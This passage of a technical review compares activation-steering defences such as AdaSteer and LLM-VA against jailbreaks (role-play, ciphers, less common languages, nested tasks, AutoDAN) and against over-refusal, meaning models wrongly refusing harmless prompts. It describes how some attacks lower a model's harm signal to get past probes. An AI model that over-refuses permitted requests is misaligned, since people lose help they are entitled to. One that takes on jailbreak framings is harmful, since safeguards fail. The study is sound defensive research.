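| Jailbreak: role-play | −71.77 | −17.51 | 0.21 (printed as −0.21) | 0.02 |
| Jailbreak: less common languages | −68.85 | −14.74 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Jailbreak: nested in another task | −65.07 | −25.55 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Jailbreak: hand-made encodings | −63.80 | −15.36 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
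| Jailbreak: automatically optimised text | −26.36 | −17.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Harmless: AlpacaEval | −50.96 | 5.98 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Harmless: OKTest | −45.62 | 15.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Harmless: XSTest | −40.65 | 18.36 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

On pos_RD, six kinds of jailbreak are on average further from refusal than any of the three harmless sets, but the automatically optimised jailbreak text is closer to refusal than all three. No single cut-off could therefore separate the harmless averages from the jailbreak averages. On pos_HD, every jailbreak average is negative and every harmless average is positive.

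Two regularities, which Zhao and colleagues call laws, determine how AdaSteer uses the readings. Under the Rejection Law, the further a jailbreak lies from refusal along d_RD, the stronger the push it needs. Under the Harmfulness Law, the harmful prompts a model answers are separated along d_HD from the harmless prompts it answers, so the reading along d_HD can show when to cancel the push toward refusal.

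Simple geometry would produce something like the Rejection Law. If the model refuses once a prompt passes a fixed point on a line, a prompt that starts further back needs a stronger push. Canesse and colleagues fitted the relationship on four models and found the expected slope on three. On Mistral 7B, however, the slope had the opposite sign, so prompts closer to refusal received the stronger push.

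### From readings to push strengths

Each strength is a straight-line function of one reading:

λ_r = w_r · pos_RD + b_r

λ_c = w_c · pos_HD + b_c

To set the first line, Zhao and colleagues take harmful prompts that the model had answered, find how strong a push makes it refuse each one, and fit those strengths against the prompts' positions. They then apply the refusal push to harmless prompts. For each one that the model now refuses, they find the value of λ_c at which it starts answering again, and fit the second line to those values.

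AdaSteer tuned both lines with a grid search on a validation set of OR-Bench hard prompts and four role-play jailbreaks, without using the other six kinds of attack. This separates tuning from testing more strictly than SCANS, which set its threshold with a sweep over the test prompts. However, OR-Bench's labels are disputed, so some of the prompts used to tune when AdaSteer favours an answer may be ones that many people would want the model to refuse.

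According to the abstract, AdaSteer learns the strengths by "logistic regression", which normally means fitting an S-shaped curve that gives a probability between 0 and 1. But the formulas here are straight lines, which Canesse and colleagues call "affine" functions. Zhao and colleagues keep the formulas' outputs within fixed limits. Without limits, an unusual prompt could get a push strong enough to garble the reply.

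For Llama 3.1, w_r is −0.02, b_r is −1.2, and the limits on λ_r are 0.08 and 0.22. At the AutoDAN average, the line gives:

−0.02 × (−74.84) − 1.2 = 0.297

This is above the upper limit, so λ_r becomes 0.22. At the XSTest average, the line gives:

−0.02 × (−40.65) − 1.2 = −0.387

A negative λ_r would push the model away from refusal, but on Llama 3.1 the lower limit raises any such value to 0.08. Every prompt therefore gets some push toward refusal, which the other term has to cancel on harmless prompts. On Gemma 2 the limits allow negative values, and λ_r averages −0.020 on XSTest, so on average the refusal term itself pushes the model toward answering.

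The published settings contain errors that would affect anyone rebuilding the system. The role-play average of −0.21 for λ_r is outside the limits for Llama 3.1, and the line gives a positive value there, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The averages of λ_c for XSTest and OKTest are 0.32 and 0.30, which is impossible if its upper limit of 0.25 is correct. For Qwen2.5, the upper and lower limits on λ_r are swapped.

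### Both pushes lie on the same line

AdaSteer adds both terms to the hidden state:

h′ = h + λ_r · v_RD + λ_c · v_HD

The first vector, v_RD, is the refusal direction d_RD itself. Zhao and colleagues build the second from both directions, in equation 9 of their paper:

v_HD = d_RD · d_RDᵀ · d_HD

The last two factors, d_RDᵀ d_HD, are the dot product of the two directions, which is a single number. If we call that number c, the equation becomes:

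v_HD = c · d_RD

The answering vector is therefore a multiple of the refusal direction, without any part of d_HD that is perpendicular to it. The formula gives the projection of d_HD onto d_RD only if d_RD has length 1. Otherwise, v_HD would lie on the same line but be longer or shorter than the true projection.

A two-dimensional example shows what the equation discards. Let d_RD = (1, 0) and d_HD = (−0.6, 0.8), and suppose that two prompts lie at (0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, −0.5) relative to m. Both have a pos_RD of 0.4, but their harmfulness readings, pos_HD, are 0.16 and −0.64 because their second coordinates differ. The dot product of the directions is −0.6, so v_HD = (−0.6, 0). Steering can therefore change only the first coordinate, even though the second affects the strength of the push.

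The equation leaves open which way v_HD points, since c can be positive or negative. Zhao and colleagues settle this by experiment. They add v_HD with a positive strength, and if the model does not become more willing to answer, they reverse it. Assuming that this leaves v_HD pointing away from refusal, we can write it as −k · d_RD, where k is the size of c. The whole intervention then reduces to:

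h′ = h + (λ_r − k · λ_c) · d_RD

This is the general steering rule again, with a factor s(x) that can take many values instead of only −1 and +1. The Llama 3.1 averages show how it works. Suppose k is 0.6, an invented value:

- XSTest: 0.08 − 0.6 × 0.32 = −0.112, a push away from refusal.
- AutoDAN: 0.22 − 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.202, a push toward refusal.

The two results have opposite signs for any k between 0.25 and about 7.3. Below 0.25, the average XSTest prompt would still get a net push toward refusal.

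With the published limits and the same k, the net strength on Llama 3.1 can range from −0.07 (away from refusal) to 0.52 (toward refusal), so a wrong reading can push a harmless prompt much further toward refusal than it can push a harmful one away. Between the limits, a small change in a reading makes a small change in the push, whereas SCANS reverses the whole push at its threshold.

Before the limits apply, λ_r − k · λ_c is a weighted sum of two projections, so AdaSteer's two readings work much like one linear probe that combines information from two layers. The harmfulness direction helps set the strength and sign of the push but doesn't add a new direction to push in.

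Canesse and colleagues' independent rebuild supports this derivation. They give the same equation and describe v_HD as the projection of the harmfulness direction onto the refusal direction, meant to counteract the refusal vector on harmless prompts. They apply the refusal term from the middle layers and the answering term in the last quarter of the layers, so the two strengths don't simply add within each layer, but every push still lies along that layer's refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues have released their code, which would show whether the original experiments followed equation 9 exactly.

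### Results on jailbreaks and harmless prompts

Each attack disguises 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The defence success rate is the share of replies that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged to explicitly reject the request. The compliance rate is the share of replies to XSTest and OKTest that GPT-4o classified as full answers. The table gives these rates as percentages, without a defence and with AdaSteer.

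| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 57 → 100 | 92 → 100 | 6 → 91 |
| Automatically written (AutoDAN) | 30 → 100 | 47 → 98 | 31 → 95 |
| Ciphers | 0 → 82 | 0 → 88 | 0 → 75 |
| Automatically optimised text | 60 → 90 | 88 → 92 | 90 → 86 |
| Hand-made encodings | 61 → 85 | 46 → 78 | 57 → 86 |
| Less common languages | 67 → 100 | 14 → 90 | 1 → 86 |
| Nested in another task | 37 → 86 | 3 → 96 | 27 → 82 |
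| **Average defence success** | 38.14 → 91.86 | 41.43 → 91.71 | 30.29 → 85.86 |
| **Average compliance** | 94.40 → 97.85 | 95.00 → 91.10 | 86.25 → 92.80 |

AdaSteer raised defence success by at least 50 points on all three models. Defence success fell on only one attack, optimised text against Gemma 2. On Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, AdaSteer also reduced over-refusal, which a one-way gate cannot do, and had a higher compliance rate than all six rival defences.

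The gain for Llama 3.1 did not carry over to harmless prompts written to resemble an attack. Canesse and colleagues found that the share of these prompts the model did not refuse fell from 97.1% without a defence to 65.3% with AdaSteer.

Some of the starting figures are hard to interpret because the judge is asked whether a reply explicitly rejects the request. A model that misreads a cipher and replies with nonsense counts as a failed defence even though it has revealed nothing dangerous, and the 0% scores on ciphers may include such replies. AdvBench was also one of the sources of prompts for the two directions, so AdaSteer may already have used some of the underlying requests, even though the disguises were new.

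Steering changed general usefulness little. Zhao and colleagues had a judge compare each steered model's AlpacaEval answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no overall preference. The steered models won 50.01% of the time on Llama 3.1, 48.36% on Qwen2.5 and 48.28% on Gemma 2. The largest model they tried was Qwen2.5 14B, whose defence success rose from 59.57% to 93.71%. They leave models with 30 billion or more parameters to later work.

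### Why Qwen2.5 refused more harmless prompts

Qwen2.5 7B is the exception. Its compliance rate fell by 3.9 points, to the lowest of the seven defences tested on that model. (Jailbreak Antidote came next lowest. Its two scores average 93.15%, although the published table gives 92.15%.)

The paper's tables are inconsistent about which test accounts for the loss. One gives AdaSteer's compliance as 87.00% on XSTest and 95.20% on OKTest, and two others give these figures the other way round. The two others must be right, because only their figures correspond to whole numbers of prompts, with 95.20% being 238 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 87.00% being 261 of OKTest's 300. Compliance therefore hardly changed on XSTest, from 96.00% to 95.20%, but fell on OKTest from 94.00% to 87.00%.

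The same check suggests that the XSTest and OKTest headings are also swapped for Llama 3.1. If so, most of the model's gain is on XSTest, which rises from 92.80% to 98.40%, while OKTest rises from 96.00% to 97.30%. The averages are the same either way.

Qwen2.5's readings explain how AdaSteer could make this mistake. The average readings are almost the same for OKTest as for jailbreaks in less common languages, so AdaSteer derives almost the same pushes from them.

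| Prompts given to Qwen2.5 7B | pos_RD | pos_HD | λ_r | λ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: OKTest | 121.98 | 42.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Harmless: XSTest | 126.10 | 36.76 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Harmless: AlpacaEval | 132.85 | 39.93 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Jailbreak: less common languages | 122.28 | 43.51 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Jailbreak: role-play | 121.11 | 39.86 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreak: ciphers | 113.82 | 54.87 | 0.17 | −0.52 |

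A push that suits the foreign-language attacks is too strong for some OKTest questions. If this table's headings are in the right order, XSTest gets a much larger push toward answering, which fits its smaller loss. The model still answered most OKTest questions and refused most of the attacks, so features that neither reading measures must also affect the reply.

The harmfulness reading is also reversed on Qwen2.5. Harmless prompts should have higher values of pos_HD because d_HD points toward them, and they do on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. On Qwen2.5, the harmless averages range from 36.76 to 42.58 and the jailbreak averages from 39.86 to 54.87, so jailbreaks tend to score higher. The fitted line compensates with a slope of −0.06, while the slopes for the other two models are positive. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the reading does not clearly separate the two kinds of prompt on Qwen2.5,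 and they attribute the good results to tuning on the validation set.

That tuning can correct a reversed reading, but it cannot separate prompts whose readings overlap. The problem may also be specific to this model or its settings, since compliance fell by only 0.70 points on Qwen2.5 3B and 0.35 points on the 14B version.

### Removing one push at a time

Ablation tests remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes. Zhao and colleagues ran AdaSteer without v_RD, without v_HD, and with v_HD replaced by a reversed copy of v_RD. Each cell gives defence success, compliance and the AlpacaEval win rate, in that order. Small differences from earlier figures come from rounding in the paper.

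| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.14 / 94.40 / 50.00 | 41.43 / 95.00 / 50.00 | 30.29 / 86.25 / 50.00 |
| Full AdaSteer | 91.86 / 97.80 / 50.01 | 91.71 / 91.10 / 48.36 | 85.86 / 92.75 / 48.28 |
| Refusal push only (no v_HD) | 91.57 / 74.35 / 45.72 | 92.86 / 79.60 / 36.37 | 92.14 / 90.15 / 33.08 |
| Answering push only (no v_RD) | 39.57 / 98.55 / 50.70 | 46.00 / 96.55 / 48.82 | 56.57 / 88.65 / 49.99 |
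| Reversed v_RD in place of v_HD | 92.14 / 95.20 / 47.02 | 87.43 / 90.55 / 48.05 | 91.43 / 96.60 / 46.00 |

Without v_HD, compliance on Llama 3.1 falls to 74.35%, about 20 points below the undefended model, because the lower limit of 0.08 on λ_r pushes every prompt toward refusal. On Llama 3.1, v_HD therefore mostly offsets AdaSteer's own refusal push. It also corrects some of the undefended model's over-refusal, since steering with v_HD alone raises compliance from 94.40% to 98.55%.

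Gemma 2 behaves differently. With the refusal push alone, it still complies more often than the undefended model, because λ_r can be negative. But its AlpacaEval win rate falls to 33.08%, so its answers got worse even though it did not refuse more of the harmless test questions.

Replacing v_HD with a reversed v_RD restores most of the compliance on Llama 3.1, to 95.20%. Zhao and colleagues take the remaining gap of 2.6 points, and the lower win rates, as evidence that steering needs both directions. Equation 9 weakens that conclusion, because if v_HD is −k · d_RD, the reversed vector is the same vector with k set to 1, and the experiment only compares two lengths along one direction. The results are also mixed, since on Gemma 2 the reversed vector gives better defence and compliance than full AdaSteer, though a lower win rate.

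This version still uses the harmfulness reading to set λ_c, so the test doesn't show whether that reading is necessary. It does suggest that a push along the refusal direction alone can keep the model from wrongly refusing a harmless prompt. A version that kept v_HD but set λ_c from pos_RD would test the reading directly.

### When the answering push helps an attack

The answering push could also make a model answer jailbreaks that it would have refused. The clearest case seems to be Llama 3.1 with attacks in less common languages. The ablation table lists defence success of 67% with no defence and 22% with the answering push alone. The 67% is doubtful, however, because the seven undefended scores for Llama 3.1 average 44.57%, not the 38.14% that the paper reports. If the 67% should be 22%, the average is exactly 38.14% and the answering push caused no fall. A 45-point error in the role-play,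 optimised-text or encodings score would also explain the difference. If the reported average is wrong instead, AdaSteer's gain on Llama 3.1 is about 47 points, not 54.

Qwen2.5 provides firmer evidence, because its refusal rates agree with its average λ_c values. The model refused 92% of role-play jailbreaks when undefended and 25% with the answering push alone. Role-play attacks have an average λ_c of 0.31, about the same as XSTest's 0.30, so AdaSteer treats them as prompts that the model ought to answer. That average comes from the few role-play attacks that the undefended model answered, but AdaSteer must also have pushed many of the others away from refusal, since the refusal rate fell to 25%.

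On Qwen2.5, cipher and nested-task attacks moved the opposite way. Their λ_c values are strongly negative, at −0.52 and −0.48, which turns the answering vector into a push toward refusal. With v_HD alone, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 23% for ciphers and from 3% to 51% for nested tasks. On Gemma 2, the average λ_c is negative for all seven kinds of jailbreak, and v_HD alone improved defence against each of them. We would expect these results if v_HD lies along the refusal direction and the sign of λ_c decides which way the model moves.

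In the full system, Qwen2.5 refuses all role-play attacks, even though they wrongly receive a push toward answering. It does so only because the refusal push outweighs the answering push, with λ_r averaging 0.19, close to its maximum of 0.2.

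## LLM-VA and the evidence that judging harm and refusing are separate signals

SCANS and AdaSteer both need extra software that reads and alters hidden states while the model runs. LLM-VA, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, instead edits the model's weights once, after which the model runs without extra software. Zhang and colleagues claim that models answer harmful prompts and refuse harmless ones because their internal signal for whether a prompt is harmless is largely unrelated to their signal for whether to answer it. The edit makes the second signal follow the first.

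### Two classifiers at every layer

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Zhang and colleagues treat each part as a separate layer, so they count 64 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. They record each part's output on harmless and toxic prompts and train two linear classifiers on it. One separates harmless prompts from toxic ones, and the other separates prompts the model answered from those it refused. Both are support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between two groups.

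Each boundary defines a unit vector perpendicular to it. The "benign vector" v_b points toward harmless prompts, and the "answer vector" v_a points toward answered prompts, so v_a is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. Projecting a part's output onto the two vectors gives a harmlessness reading and an answer reading.

Zhang and colleagues found that the angle between v_a and v_b was roughly 90 degrees in all 12 models they measured. In Llama 3.1 8B, some toxic prompts had a positive answer reading and some harmless ones had a negative reading, which correspond to the two errors of answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training causes the separation, because developers pursue helpfulness and harmlessness as largely separate goals.

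Zhang and colleagues edit only the 30 to 60 highest-scoring parts, depending on the model (42 in Llama 3.1 8B). A part scores high if its classifiers are accurate on held-out prompts and its two vectors line up with those of the model's final hidden state. Editing too many parts changes the early layers, and the model's general ability then drops sharply.

### The smallest edit that ties answering to harm

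Let W be the last weight matrix in a part and x the row of numbers that enters it. The output is xW, the answer reading is xWv_a, and the harmlessness reading is xWv_b. Zhang and colleagues look for a change Δ to the weights that makes the new answer reading a scaled copy of the old harmlessness reading, whatever the input:

x(W + Δ)v_a = (σ_a/σ_b) · xWv_b, for every x

Here σ_a and σ_b are the standard deviations of the two readings over the training prompts, and their ratio puts the readings on the same scale. Because the condition holds for every x, we can drop x and rearrange:

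Δv_a = (σ_a/σ_b)Wv_b − Wv_a

Call the right-hand side c. Many matrices satisfy Δv_a = c, because the equation fixes only what Δ does to v_a. One of them is:

Δ = c·v_aᵀ = ((σ_a/σ_b)Wv_b − Wv_a)v_aᵀ

The update Δ works because v_a has length 1, so v_aᵀv_a = 1 and Δv_a = c. Therefore (W + Δ)v_a = Wv_a + (σ_a/σ_b)Wv_b − Wv_a = (σ_a/σ_b)Wv_b, as required.

It is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Every solution has the form c·v_aᵀ + N, where Nv_a = 0. The sum of its squared entries is ‖c·v_aᵀ‖² + ‖N‖², because the cross term 2cᵀNv_a is zero, so the sum is smallest when N = 0.

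Editing one part changes the inputs to all later parts, which shifts their vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeat the process up to 30 times, retraining the classifiers each time, and keep the version that scores best on a validation set.

### Bidirectional steering built into the weights

Writing o for a part's original output xW, we can restate the edit as a change to that output:

o′ = o + ((σ_a/σ_b)(o · v_b) − o · v_a) · v_a

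This has the form of the general steering rule, with v_a as the fixed vector. LLM-VA is therefore a kind of bidirectional steering, although it needs no separate steering step. Unlike the push in SCANS, which jumps at a threshold, its push grows with the harmlessness reading. LLM-VA also erases the part's own answer reading before adding the new one.

Suppose v_a = (1, 0), v_b = (0, 1) and σ_a/σ_b = 2. For the question about killing the lights, one part of the model outputs (−1.2, 0.9), which favours refusal although the prompt reads as harmless. The edit changes this output to (1.8, 0.9), which favours an answer. For a jailbreak, the edit changes the output from (1.0, −0.7) to (−1.4, −0.7), which favours refusal.

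Suppose a harmful request is at (−1.5, 0.2), with a harmlessness reading that is slightly too high. The original part would have helped the model refuse it, but the edit changes the output to (0.4, 0.2). Real models add up the outputs of many parts, so one wrong reading may not decide the reply. If most of the edited parts give a harmful prompt too high a harmlessness reading, however, LLM-VA makes the model more likely to answer it, as SCANS does when its score falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

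Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that once answering depends on the harm signal, an attacker who can manipulate that signal may get past the defence.

### Results on the prompts used for training

The 12 models have between 3 billion and about 15 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Zhang and colleagues took 500 prompts from each of four collections. The toxic prompts came from two parts of S-Eval, and the harmless ones came from ORFuzzSet and Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions. They used 80% of the prompts for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which leaves 200 test prompts per model. They ran each experiment once.

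The LLM-VA paper reports selecting prompts on which the original models had failed. If each model had faced only its own failures, its initial error rates would have been 100%. But Llama 3.1 8B answered only 7% of the toxic test prompts and refused 53% of the harmless ones, so many of the prompts must have been chosen because other models failed on them. This selection favours difficult prompts, so the error rates do not describe normal use.

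On average, LLM-VA lowered the attack success rate by 18.5 points and over-refusal by 22 points. The attack success rate here is the share of toxic prompts, disguised or not, that the model answers. Each model improved mainly where it had been weaker. Mistral 7B, which had answered 81% of the toxic prompts, became safer, and Llama 3.1 8B became less prone to over-refusal.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two errors in an F1 score:

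F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C)

A is the number of harmless prompts answered, B the number of toxic prompts answered, and C the number of harmless prompts refused. The average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.77. LLM-VA had the best score on 8 of the 12 models, and its average was 11.45% higher than that of AlphaSteer, the next best method.

The formula does not directly count refusals of toxic prompts, so it favours models that answer a lot. On a test set with 100 prompts of each kind, a model that answered everything would score 200/300, or 0.67. The original models averaged 0.56, so a model could make part of the gain to 0.77 without telling the two kinds apart. The fall in each error rate is better evidence that the edit works.

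The edited models kept 95.92% of their scores on six tests of language and arithmetic. Arithmetic suffered most, at 91.60%.

### Unseen prompts, and SCANS as a baseline

The gains were smaller on datasets not used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested every method on AdvBench, XSTest and OR-Bench. Each cell in the table gives the share of AdvBench requests that the model answered, the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that it refused, and the F1 score over all unseen prompts. The last row gives the mean of the published figures for all 12 models.

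| Model | Original | LLM-VA | SCANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% / 48.2% / 0.71 | 7.7% / 46.9% / 0.71 | 0.2% / 72.5% / 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6% / 80.5% / 0.41 | 2.9% / 82.4% / 0.38 | 3.1% / 59.8% / 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4% / 7.3% / 0.79 | 27.3% / 37.3% / 0.72 | 74.4% / 18.6% / 0.72 |
| Phi-4 4B | 0.6% / 58.8% / 0.63 | 0.6% / 18.7% / 0.88 | 10.2% / 36.0% / 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% / 24.6% / 0.86 | 3.7% / 19.9% / 0.87 | 1.5% / 40.6% / 0.76 |
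| Qwen3 14B | 0.2% / 40.3% / 0.77 | 4.8% / 51.9% / 0.68 | 29.0% / 35.9% / 0.70 |
| **Mean of 12 models** | 5.1% / 45.3% / 0.70 | 4.9% / 41.9% / 0.73 | 11.7% / 49.9% / 0.64 |

The two Phi-4 models account for all of LLM-VA's average gain. Over the other ten, mean F1 fell from 0.727 to 0.720. The AdvBench mean is also misleading, because Mistral's large improvement hides the fact that nine of the 12 models answered more of the benchmark's openly harmful requests after the edit. Llama 3.1 8B went from answering 3 of the 520 requests to answering 40, while its over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by little more than one point.

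Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer partly to inconsistent definitions of harm, citing their earlier finding about OR-Bench's labels. Inconsistent definitions may explain the results on OR-Bench, but not why the models answered more AdvBench requests, since few people would dispute that those are harmful.

SCANS did worse, with an F1 score below the original model's on 8 of the 12 models. On four of them, it increased both the share of AdvBench requests answered and the share of OR-Bench prompts refused. The results for Gemma 2 9B can be roughly compared with SCANS's published results. Cao and colleagues used SCANS to nearly halve the model's refusals of safe XSTest questions, but Zhang and colleagues saw them rise slightly, from 28.7% to 29.3%, on what seems to be a subset of the questions.

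Borrowed settings may be part of the reason. Where a method's original paper had no settings for a model, Zhang and colleagues used those for a similar one. SCANS is so sensitive to its threshold that a borrowed value could easily put many prompts on the wrong side of it.

SCANS also did the most damage to general ability, but the size of the loss is unclear. Zhang and colleagues write that it had the largest "utility degradation (averaging 40.98%)", which would mean that the models kept about 59% of their scores. But 40.98% is probably the share they kept, which would make the loss about 59%. The figures given for simple vector steering, which "performs better (89.74%)", and for AlphaSteer (94.50%) are both shares kept, and the accompanying chart also plots utility kept. Either loss is far greater than Cao and colleagues reported on MMLU, where their worst case, Llama 2 7B, kept about 86%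 of its score.

### What a right angle does and does not prove

Zhang and colleagues use the 90-degree angle to argue that earlier steering methods cannot fix both errors. They reason that if v_a and v_b are perpendicular, the answer reading carries no information about harm, and changing the strength of v_a must affect harmless and toxic prompts equally.

The first step does not follow, because readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together. If harmless prompts sit at (1, 1) and harmful ones at (−1, −1), knowing either coordinate is enough to work out the other. Zhang and colleagues' own figures for Llama 3.1 8B show such a link. The model answered 47% of the harmless test prompts and 7% of the toxic ones, so about 87% of the prompts it answered were harmless. A reading that predicted whether the model would answer would therefore be a useful, if imperfect, guide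 to whether a prompt was harmful.

Chance would also produce a nearly right angle, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are usually within two degrees of perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues reply that their vectors classify prompts accurately, which random vectors would not. But they took the angles from only 256 prompts, and with so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels perfectly. Accuracy is therefore informative only on held-out prompts, which they do use when choosing which parts to edit. A rotation test gives better evidence that the vectors matter. When they rotated both vectors by a random 90 degrees before making the edit, the F1 score fell by 24.82% on average.

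The angle also depends on how it is measured. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction in the same Llama model. They computed each direction as a difference in means over whole hidden states, and took the two from different tokens. The directions were most alike around layer 12, where they nearly shared an axis, and were nearly perpendicular only in the late layers. So the two signals separate in this model, but not at every layer on every measure.

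Even if v_a and v_b were exactly perpendicular, that would not rule out SCANS or AdaSteer. The argument applies to methods that push every prompt by the same amount, but a bidirectional method can use a separate reading of harm to choose which way to push. Perpendicular directions would make this easier, because a push along v_a would leave the reading along v_b unchanged. LLM-VA itself depends on this arrangement, since it reads v_b and pushes along v_a.

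### Reading harm before refusal takes shape

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 study of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, gives more direct evidence for two signals. It compares the hidden state of the last token of the user's text with that of the last of the few template tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of the user's turn.

Prompts that a model gets wrong help show whether its hidden states group by harmfulness or by refusal. At the end of the user's text, the hidden states of harmless prompts that the model refused were closer to those of other harmless prompts, and those of harmful prompts that it answered were closer to those of other harmful prompts. A few tokens later, at the end of the template, the hidden states grouped by the model's behaviour, so wrongly refused harmless prompts were near refused harmful ones. Removing the template tokens also made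 the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal is partly formed at those tokens.

SCANS adds "Sure" to keep an upcoming refusal from skewing its probe's results. Reading the hidden state a few tokens earlier may also prevent this, without the added word.

The difference in means at the end of the user's text gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2 its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1, according to the *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* slides. Steering along either direction makes the model refuse harmless prompts, so refusals alone cannot show whether the two directions do different things.

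The study therefore adds a question to each prompt, asking whether the prompt could cause harm and telling the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt, the unsteered model replies "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". For a harmful prompt, reversing the push along the harmfulness direction changes the reply from "Certainly" to "No".

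The result is stronger evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. On harmful prompts, pushing along the refusal direction also produces "No", so it may favour negative words regardless of the model's judgement. A reader of the *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* blog post similarly noted that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction mostly triggers refusal words and may not represent a deeper decision to decline.

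They also built a detector from the harmfulness signal. With Qwen2, it detected 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. But the harmfulness direction varied more across kinds of risk than the refusal direction did. A probe built from one collection of harmful requests, like the 64 AdvBench prompts in SCANS, could therefore miss other kinds of harm.

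Some jailbreaks also weaken the harm signal. Chua and colleagues examined three kinds of successful attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Role-play attacks left the harmfulness reading high and lowered the refusal reading, so a harm probe could catch them. Attacks that reword the request lowered the harmfulness reading and left the refusal reading high, and attacks that hide the request in computer code lowered both. A bidirectional system that reads only the prompt would probably steer the model away from refusing the last two kinds.

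The harm signal returned as the model wrote its reply, strongly for the first two kinds of attack and more weakly for code. Chua and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together in both the prompt and the reply. They report that this cut average attack success to less than a quarter of its original level on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and that the models refused fewer harmless prompts. Their method has the same aim as LLM-VA, but it needs training and adds a second chance to detect harm.

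### Stronger pushes raise both refusal rates

If harm and refusal are separate, a better choice of refusal direction might make a model refuse harmful prompts without affecting harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 directions, each built from a different set of prompts. Most sets contained prompts that a model should decline, such as hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. One set contained prompts that models tend to decline wrongly. Many of the directions were far from parallel, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

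Joad and colleagues then pushed every prompt along each direction, with no probe to choose between them. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the 11 directions. Half of the prompts were harmful, and the last column shows the share of all prompts that the model handled correctly.

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
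| 10 | 94% | 23% | 85% |
| 30 | 96% | 55% | 71% |
| 60 | 99% | 86% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 51% |

Raising the strength from 10 to 60 increased refusal of harmful prompts by about 5 points and over-refusal by about 62 points. Llama 3 8B also ended up refusing nearly all prompts, harmful or harmless. Without steering, it refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones. These rates averaged 55% and 31% at a strength of 1, and 95% and 94% at 2.5.

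The refusal rates before steering are uncertain. Joad and colleagues chose the 200 test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse exactly half of each kind, but their figures for unsteered Llama 3 do not match that. On Gemma 2, over-refusal was 23% at the weakest steering strength, though steering toward refusal should not have lowered it from 50%. The table is therefore good evidence of how the rates change as steering gets stronger, but it cannot show what the weakest steering achieved.

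The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals they produced. Pushing Gemma 2 along the direction for incomplete questions produced replies about not understanding, and pushing it along the hate-speech direction usually produced moral or safety objections.

The experiment suggests that changing the refusal direction will not make bidirectional steering selective. The selectivity has to come from the factor s(x), and so from the probe. AdaSteer's ablations fit this, since a reversed refusal vector produced most of the effect of its second vector while the harmfulness reading still set the strength.

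### Removing only the false refusals

Another approach is to find what is specific to wrongful refusals and remove it. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this with a single vector and no probe. They compute a false-refusal vector f by subtracting the mean hidden state of ordinary harmless prompts from that of harmless prompts that look dangerous. They compute a true-refusal vector r in the same way from harmful and harmless prompts.

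The two overlap, so erasing f could also weaken justified refusals. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the part of f that lies along r:

u = f − (f · r)r, with r scaled to length 1

They then scale u to length 1 and erase it from the hidden states of every prompt:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Erasing u from a hidden state doesn't change the reading along r, because u is perpendicular to r. For example, if r = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8), then u points along (0, 1). Erasing u from the hidden state (2.4, 0.8) gives (2.4, 0), so the reading along r is still 2.4.

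Joad and colleagues' measurements partly support the idea. They computed one direction from answered harmless prompts to wrongly refused ones, and another from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. But false-refusal directions from two different collections of prompts also had a similarity of only about 0.15, so a vector built from one kind of false refusal may have little effect on another. This second comparison is rough because one of the collections had just 23 wrongly refused prompts.

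The method did carry over to new prompts when Goyal and Daumé retested it in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They built the vectors with one over-refusal dataset, PHTest, and tested the models on the hard subset of another, OR-Bench. The safety columns give the share of replies to harmful requests that a safety model judged harmless, first for plain JailbreakBench requests and then for the same requests preceded by a jailbreak text.

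| Model | OR-Bench prompts not refused | Safe replies, plain requests | Safe replies, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
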